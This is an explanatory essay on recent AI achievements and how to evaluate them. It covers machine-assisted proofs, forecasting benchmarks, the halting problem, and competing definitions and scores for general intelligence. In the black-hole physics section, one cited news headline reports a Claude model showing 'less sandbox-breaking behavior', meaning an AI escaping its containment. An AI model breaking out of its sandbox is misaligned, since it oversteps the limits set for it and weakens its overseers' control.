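The code and the paper can also contain different arguments. In September OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. Outsiders can't make even this check on a claim from 26 October that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis, because OpenAI is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examine it.

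### Proofs that nobody can explain

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he says he can't yet explain. It adds that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* states that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof, but the two articles may be describing different checks. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof.

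A mathematician whose theorem assumes the Riemann hypothesis needs only a certified proof of the hypothesis. Such a proof is much less useful to someone who wants to know why the primes behave as they do. The ideal answer is usable as well as correct, and some of OpenAI's manuscripts are poor by that standard. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI junk that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him.

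Mathematicians did get an explanation in another case. Researchers at the start-up Physical Superintelligence used Fable 5.2 to look for a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be at certain yes-or-no problems. According to 72news.ru, they improved the result twice and checked it in Lean, and then four researchers at Stanford wrote out the argument and explained it in detail. Andris Ambainis, who proposed the conjecture with Scott Aaronson in 2011, had accepted that he would never solve it.

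OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of another old conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November. The conjecture implies that some algebraic expressions are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently. Three separately written checkers have accepted Anthropic's Lean proof, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that no full review by mathematicians is on record.

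### When no program can check the answer

Physicists seldom have a proof checker like Lean. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes, both set in simplified universes where a theory with gravity is equivalent to a quantum theory without it. In 1983 physicists showed that black holes form abruptly as a large universe of this kind heats up. Others began the calculation for very small universes in 2003 but found it too laborious to finish. Fable completed it largely on its own and found that the change is abrupt there too, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In the second problem, it found the exact limit of a technique that physicists had used for more than 15 years to rule out theories of quantum gravity.

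Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) is the main source for both claims, and the news reports repeat the company's account. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) points out, the preprint on the first problem names only an internal Claude research model, without a version. The preprint does give the number the model calculated, so another group could repeat the work. Until somebody does, the results are plausible but unconfirmed.

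Experts sometimes check a model's answer themselves and repair errors that could mislead other readers. The physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi were stuck on the jamming problem, which concerns how a disordered material suddenly turns rigid, and asked Claude for a solution. Its proof contained many errors, but the approach looked promising, and they turned it into a surprisingly simple argument, according to Lee (2026), in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*.

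Another difficulty is that nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, avoided this problem by challenging AI companies with a calculation whose difficulty he could judge because he had attempted similar ones. The challenge was to calculate a particle-physics quantity at "nine loops", a very high level of precision. Von Hippel (2026), *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest post on Anthropic's site, describes how Claude met the challenge within about a month.

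A Stanford-led group published the Unsolved Questions benchmark, which covers a wider range of subjects, in August 2025. Its 500 questions had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Other language models screen each proposed answer for mistakes, and people then check the ones that pass. The best model at the time produced answers that passed the screen for 15% of the questions, and human reviewers confirmed that some of those answers were correct. Some questions may have gone unanswered because they interested no one, so the set is a less certain test of difficulty than Bloom's 68 problems.

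### Forecasts

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain in Lisbon is not wrong if it rains. Testers can only judge such answers in bulk, and a common way is the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability given to event *i*, and *o<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a well-calibrated forecaster who is always 90% sure averages 0.09.

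Knowing a lot of science doesn't seem to make a model good at predicting new advances. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built questions from 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. One was a mouse study, published in December 2025, of a new type of drug that strengthened the painkilling effect of opioids without worsening their effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 had to say whether anyone would show this by December 2025, choose the most likely approach from four, propose a method of its own and predict the month of publication. It answered no, chose the wrong approach and guessed November 2029.

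These are the results for advances after each model's knowledge cutoff:

| Model | Will it happen? (chance 50%) | Which approach? (chance 25%) | Proposed method, out of 10 | Average date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.0 | 9.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.0 | 12.6 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.2 | 15.7 months late |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.3 | 35.9 months late |
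| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.9 | 25.6 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.5 | 4.9 months late |

The models were good at picking the approach but no better than chance at predicting whether the advance would happen. Wu and colleagues conclude that forecasting is a separate ability. Letting the models search for material from before the cutoff helped but didn't close the gap.

The yes-or-no questions probably measure something besides foresight, so the scores are weaker evidence of poor foresight than they seem. GPT-5.4 said no to the opioid question because such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by a given month, and a careful pharmacologist might have said the same. GPT-5.4 also did hardly any better on advances from before its cutoff, which its training data could have included, and got about 50% of those questions right.

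The predicted dates are late partly because of how the researchers chose the events. Suppose a breakthrough is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years. A sensible forecaster would name a date five years away. If testers include only breakthroughs that came within two years, that forecaster will seem about four years too late on average. A program that answered "February 2025" every time would never have been off by more than 13 months, while GPT-4o, which was tested on events from the whole period, was off by more than a year on about three quarters of them.

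Models do better in public forecasting contests, where most questions are about politics, economics and other news. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a forecasting website. An AI system has since won the cup for the first time. These systems search the news and can update every forecast each day, which few people have time to do, though a single win can also be due in large part to luck.

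Averages over many questions are more reliable evidence. In October 2025, the best language model on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081. The institute's trend line projected that the two scores would meet around the end of 2026. These results are consistent with those of Wu and colleagues, who asked about individual scientific advances and mostly did not let the models search.

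### Facts that nobody wrote down

Suppose a couple tossed a coin in 1962 to decide who would wash up, and told nobody how it landed. The best possible answer to "Was it heads?" is 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Someone who claims to be 90% sure of heads can expect a worse score, 0.41. A more intelligent system can't improve on 50%, because the evidence that would settle the question no longer exists.

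A question about a stranger's breakfast is slightly different, because something is known about what people eat. If a survey from the time found that 60% of people in the town ate porridge, the best answer is "porridge, with a probability of about 60%". AA-Omniscience adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so plain "porridge" would gain 0.2 points on average. If the penalty were three points, the same answer would lose 0.6 on average. The person asking usually knows how bad a mistake would be, so the probability is more useful to them than a confident guess or a bare "I don't know".

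Intelligence helps when a fact has left traces that nobody has recognised. Tree rings, for example, can reveal a drought that no chronicle mentions. A good system therefore looks for indirect evidence before concluding that a question can't be answered.

Somebody already knows the answer to a question about a private fact. A language model cannot work out a rival firm's sealed bid by reasoning, but it can help by saying when the buyer has to publish the bids and by estimating a range from earlier contracts. For a stranger's medical history, the best reply may be to decline even to guess.

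### Why no program can answer everything

Turing's result about programs that stop, mentioned at the beginning, has a short proof.

1. Suppose there is a program *H* that can take any program and any input and always say correctly whether that program would eventually stop.
2. Use it to write another program, *D*, which reads the text of a program and asks *H* whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If *H* says yes, *D* runs forever. If *H* says no, *D* stops.
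3. Now give *D* its own text. If *H* says that *D* will stop, *D* runs forever. If *H* says that *D* will run forever, *D* stops.
4. *H* is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists.

A computer system that correctly answered every question would be able to tell whether any program eventually stops, as *H* would, so it can't exist either. More training data or computing power would not change this. But the proof rules out only a system that always answers and is right about every program. A system can still run a program and report that it has stopped, prove that certain programs never will, and decline to answer about the rest.

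The proof doesn't show that people can answer questions machines can't. A program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. No mathematician knows whether it would ever stop, which is the open problem in the first row of the table. If a computer could in principle simulate human reasoning, the limit applies to people as well. If it couldn't, the proof doesn't apply to people, but nobody has shown that a person can do what *H* was supposed to do. People and machines also share a simpler limit, because neither can correctly answer "Will you say no to this question?" with a yes or no.

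Undecidable problems also occur in ordinary algebra. The equation *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has a solution in whole numbers, *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, which a computer finds at once by trial. If an equation has no solution, the search never ends, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no method can determine for every equation whether a whole-number solution exists. One of OpenAI's manuscripts contains a claimed proof that the same is true of solutions in fractions. The proof relies on two other results from the release that, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed.

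Mathematicians also call a statement undecidable if the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute it. The best-known case is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. A good answer to whether the hypothesis is true explains that those axioms can't settle it and describes what follows from accepting or rejecting it.

### Questions of value

People who agree on every fact about traffic can still disagree about banning cars from a town centre. Some care more about clean air, and others about shopkeepers or about disabled people who depend on driving. Philosophers dispute whether such questions have correct answers. Even if they do, there is no agreed answer key for marking a model's responses, and Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions about ethics for this kind of reason.

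Testers can still check much of a good answer. A model might misstate how much a ban in a similar town reduced pollution, or overlook the effect on deliveries. It might also defend a policy when one party proposes it and attack the same policy when another does. Testers can detect this inconsistency by swapping the parties' names, much as they reorder the options in other tests.

They can also test whether a model understands a view it is asked to describe. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", in which someone argues for a position they reject and its real supporters try to tell that person from one of their own. A model that passed for both sides of the argument about cars would give people the case that a well-informed supporter of each side would make, which is about the most a divided panel of experts could offer.

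A model should answer plainly, without setting out both sides, when nearly everyone who has thought about a question agrees. Someone who asks whether slavery was wrong should get a plain yes. It is harder to say what a model should do when a user asks for its own opinion on a disputed matter. A model that always refuses is less useful than a thoughtful friend, but always answering could let one company's training choices influence the opinions of millions of people.

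## Whether the record amounts to general intelligence

The same generation of language models can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove and can also miscount coffee mugs. In February 2026, before most of those proofs, four researchers argued in *Nature* that current models already have general intelligence. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy.

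The essay by Chen's group, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, starts from a common definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". It doesn't require perfection or universal knowledge, because experts make mistakes even in their own fields and nobody masters every subject. Nor does it require a system to work like a human brain or surpass human ability. In an argument quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen's group says that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way.

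Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego summarises the three levels of evidence that Chen's group accepts. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The group holds that the leading models had reached the expert level, and that few humans go beyond it.

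In a 2025 study of conversations, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual people. A perfect imitation would be chosen about half the time, so the judges must have been relying on their idea of how people write, which the model fitted better than the people did.

The levels also work better for people than for models. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly count mugs, so no examiner needs to check, but nobody can assume that of a model.

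Chen's group answers several standard objections by pointing to people who have the same defect. It replies to the objection that models hallucinate by noting that people have false memories, and to the objection that models need far more examples than a child does by noting that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is as good as one who took one year. One commenter at Daily Nous replies that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their own answers may be weak, whereas a model's mistakes are unpredictable. That was a fair description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but some newer models are much better calibrated.

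The essay is less convincing on whether general intelligence requires a body. Daniel Story, another commenter, notes that the essay first defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then says that including tasks that involve movement is anthropocentric.

Critics also object that models don't set their own goals. Chen's group compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked but could still count as intelligent. Will Conner thinks this reply is too hasty, because general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to pursue them. But a system could answer any question without setting its own goals, so a model that lacks general intelligence in this sense might still answer just as well.

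### Whether exams mean the same thing for machines

A law student who passes the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, because the exam tests knowledge and reasoning that the job requires. University of Sydney academics Riemer and Peter (2026) argue in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* that a model's pass shows only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions. They compare reading more into the pass to concluding that a calculator understands mathematics because it solves equations quickly.

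Nobody can assume that an exam predicts the same things for a model as for a person, but that doesn't mean it predicts nothing, and researchers can check what it does predict. In the Oxford trial, models' high scores on medical licensing questions did not predict how well people did with a model's help. In mathematics, models first excelled at problems with known answers and then began to settle open ones, so the exams were measuring something that carried over to open problems.

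In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the general ability it is meant to measure. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* how easily a test can lack it. Clever Hans, a German horse, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, and a formal inquiry in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. Hans had been watching the questioner's face for cues to stop tapping.

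Mitchell wants AI researchers to run controls like Pfungst's. She and Martha Lewis did so with puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to?" GPT-3 had reportedly matched or beaten people on this kind of analogy. When Mitchell and Lewis reordered some letters of the alphabet, or replaced them with symbols, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse.

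In a later experiment, Mitchell's group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models visual puzzles, each built around a simple concept such as inside and outside. The models had to produce the right pattern and state the rule behind it. When the pattern was right, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. The other rules were either wrong or fitted the examples by accident. This doesn't affect a user who wants only the answer until the accidental rule and the intended rule give different answers.

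*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is a reply to the *Nature* essay. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is one of the best-known critics of language models. The reply cites an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give firm ratings.

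Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also object that Chen's group has lowered the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. In their view, current models fall short because they lack lasting goals, depend on people to set up and correct their work, and respond too strongly to how a question is worded.

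Parts of their case have become less convincing. They explained the solutions to open mathematical problems as fast searching and recombining of known techniques, and noted that some Erdős problems were merely obscure. Obscurity can't explain the claimed results on the Riemann zeta function, if those results hold. Their economic evidence is also weak. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but firms can take years to reorganise around a new tool, however clever it is. Their complaint about reliability remains much more convincing, given the results of the repeated easy questions and the professional tests.

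Pesce (2026), in *Evaluating Intelligence*, draws the opposite conclusion from the problems with tests. He argues that tests of machines and tests of people must both be measuring general intelligence because they fail for the same reasons: the ability can't be divided neatly into parts, and every measure becomes a target. But hospital waiting times also become targets, so the fact that a measure becomes a target doesn't show that it measures intelligence.

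### Good answers without intelligence, and intelligence without good answers

In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues against Chen's group using the idea behind Blockhead, Ned Block's imagined machine with a prepared reply to everything. If a lookup table could do every task that is done through a keyboard, he argues, then doing those tasks can't be what makes something intelligent.

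Real models can't work like Blockhead. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible 20-word messages is

$$10{,}000^{20} = 10^{80},$$

which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these messages are gibberish, but if only one in 10<sup>30</sup> made sense, there would still be 10<sup>50</sup> to prepare for. A model with a trillion weights has 10<sup>12</sup> numbers in which to store everything it can do. Whatever lets it answer new questions must be far more economical than a list of replies.

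Maudlin accepts that the table is impossible to build, but says its size doesn't matter because the example still shows that good output alone does not prove intelligence. He adds that language models show how small an unintelligent system with mostly good output can be, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what is in dispute.

He has a better argument about evidence. A shopper can tell real fruit at a glance, but not in a town where many people make convincing imitations. Similarly, an essay is good evidence of intelligence when a person wrote it unaided, but weaker evidence when it comes from a model trained on a vast amount of human text. Unfamiliar questions are therefore especially important, because imitation should help least with them.

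Many critics think models succeed only by interpolation, which means filling in between examples they have seen. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) objects that the idea is hard to apply to data with very many dimensions. Suppose a text has 1,000 independent features, and a new text has a 99% chance of falling within the range of the training data on each. The chance that it does so on all of them is

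$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about one in 23,000. Almost every new text then lies outside the familiar range on some feature, and "mere interpolation" stops being much of an explanation.

The same contributor points to research on what happens inside the models. Some models contain components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely to come next. If a user invents the words "blick torvan" and later writes "blick" again, an induction head makes "torvan" more likely. The model has never seen the pair in training, so it must be applying a procedure to new material rather than looking up a stored reply, though this is a long way from general intelligence.

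Intelligence doesn't require good answers either. A ten-year-old who has never heard of Estonia and can't solve an equation would fail almost every exam described so far, yet Chen's group and most of its critics would grant that the child has general intelligence. The child can learn about Estonia this afternoon and still remember it next week, which some researchers think models can't do.

### A score for ten abilities

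In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues try to measure general intelligence instead of arguing about it. The 33 co-authors include Marcus and people far more optimistic about AI. They define AGI as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they draw on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human test results and which underlies most modern IQ tests.

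The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten, give each a maximum of ten points and add up the results:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
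| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (AGI score)** | **27%** | **57%** |

Testers assess memory storage by asking a model to recall the name of someone it "met" yesterday, for example, or to summarise the end of a draft novel from an earlier session. Both models scored zero because their weights stop changing after training. Developers can work around this by feeding old conversations back in as text, but this uses a lot of computation and fails on tasks that take weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues call the workaround a "capability contortion". They also apply the term to web search, which can hide a model's poor recall.

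The workarounds are legitimate for someone who only wants an answer, just as a doctor can legitimately check a dose in a handbook. They matter more when a user asks "What did we decide about the roof last month?" and the relevant conversation no longer fits into the model's input.

The score doesn't measure how close a system is to a panel of experts. A score of 100% would mean matching a highly proficient adult, and one of the sample questions is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. An oracle that answered every written question perfectly but couldn't see, hear or remember past sessions could get full marks for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and retrieval. It would get only 2 points for working memory, since the other 8 involve sounds and images, and none for storage, sight or hearing. If it also got GPT-5's 3 points for speed, its total would be 55%,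 slightly below GPT-5's.

### What equal weights conceal

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted every ability equally to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system unable to retain anything loses only ten points for that. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system that scored 90% but could not store memories would have a kind of amnesia.

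Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes how the scores combine. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score for ability *i* and there are *n* abilities, the generalised mean is

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and strengths fully offset weaknesses. As *p* falls, weak abilities lower the result more. It becomes the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at −1. Fourati averages the results for *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (the figure in an earlier version of the definition) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

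A score of zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. The choice of that number has a large effect. With the scores in the table, counting GPT-5's storage score as 1% instead of 0.0001% raises its geometric mean from about 15% to 39% and Fourati's overall measure from roughly 24% to 36%, although no tester could tell a storage ability of 1% from one of zero.

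He also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated tests have no common scale. His general objection is still sound. Raising GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 30% would lift the ordinary average by only three points, which seems too little for the difference between an assistant that forgets everything and one that remembers some of it.

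*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different problem. The definition covers ten abilities across many domains, and no company can drop the inconvenient ones after seeing its results, but it doesn't require a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions. It also leaves unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

No comparable scores are available for the models of late 2026. In August the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Some scores would surely be higher now. For example, GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, and Gemini 4 Carbon invents answers far less often on AA-Omniscience.

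Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expected ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. A model with full marks everywhere else would still need more than half the points for storage to score above 95%, so his forecast depends largely on progress in storage.

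### Games without instructions

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns something new, a narrower standard than a broad set of abilities. The first two ARC tests used static puzzles like those in Mitchell's experiment. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the plan for a third, made up of previously unseen interactive environments that are easy for people but hard for AI.

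ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, resembles a collection of small video games without instructions. A player has to work out by trial and error what each action does and what the goal is, and then reach that goal. People can solve every environment.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores efficiency as well as success. Testers count every action a player takes on first meeting an environment, including exploratory ones, and compare the count with a human baseline. Each completed level earns between 0%, for very inefficient play, and 115%, for beating the baseline. Testers take a weighted average of the levels in each environment, then average the environments. The maximum total is 100%. A model that finishes only after trying thousands of moves can therefore score close to zero.

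The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has reported these results:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 (revised) | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

A harness is the software around a model that shows it each screen, keeps a record of earlier moves and turns its replies into actions. The foundation treats the score from its standard harness as the fair comparison between companies. The other harness used features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model can still see as a game goes on. The model was the same in both, so about 37 points came from better record-keeping. People use their own memory when they play, which is an argument for counting the higher score. But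 a company that helps design the harness may fit it to the test.

This rise counts against the view that models can only repeat what they have seen, since the test was built to prevent that. Developers may have trained their models on similar games after March, which would explain some of the rise, though people who have played many video games also do better at new ones. ARC-AGI-3 still covers only a small part of what Quattrociocchi and colleagues ask for. Each game is a closed world with a definite goal and quick feedback, both of which are missing for much of the day on a hospital ward.

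OpenAI says that Astra saturates the test. The ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, and Marcus disputed in September that Astra is AGI.

### Jagged AGI

In April 2025 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about using AI, proposed the term "jagged AGI" after trying o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He meant a system that outdoes people in enough areas to change how they work, but is so unreliable that users often need expertise to know where it will fail. One of his examples was an altered riddle in which a surgeon sees an injured boy and says, "I can operate on this boy!" The model's answer was that the surgeon must be the boy's mother. That answers the familiar version, in which the surgeon refuses to operate on a son, but the altered version has no refusal to explain.

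Mollick's term "jagged" describes the record well, but how jagged an intelligence looks depends on whose abilities are the standard. Human intelligence would look like it had many gaps on an exam made of tasks that are easy for models, such as reading *Moby-Dick* in a minute and then translating any paragraph into Finnish.

The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) goes further and argues that the question itself is flawed. Human-level intelligence covers many related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had earlier supported yes by comparing models to ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its successors improved on a generality it already had. The comparison fails if models lack something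 other than speed and reliability, and lasting memory is the best candidate.

At the start of 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's deep-learning team, proposed a test of general intelligence. A judge gives a person or an AI a computer with a web browser and video calls, trains them for a job such as answering customers' calls, and then has them do it for several days with continuing feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Developers can't prepare for a job the judge hasn't yet chosen, and a system that forgets corrections from one day to the next will probably fail.
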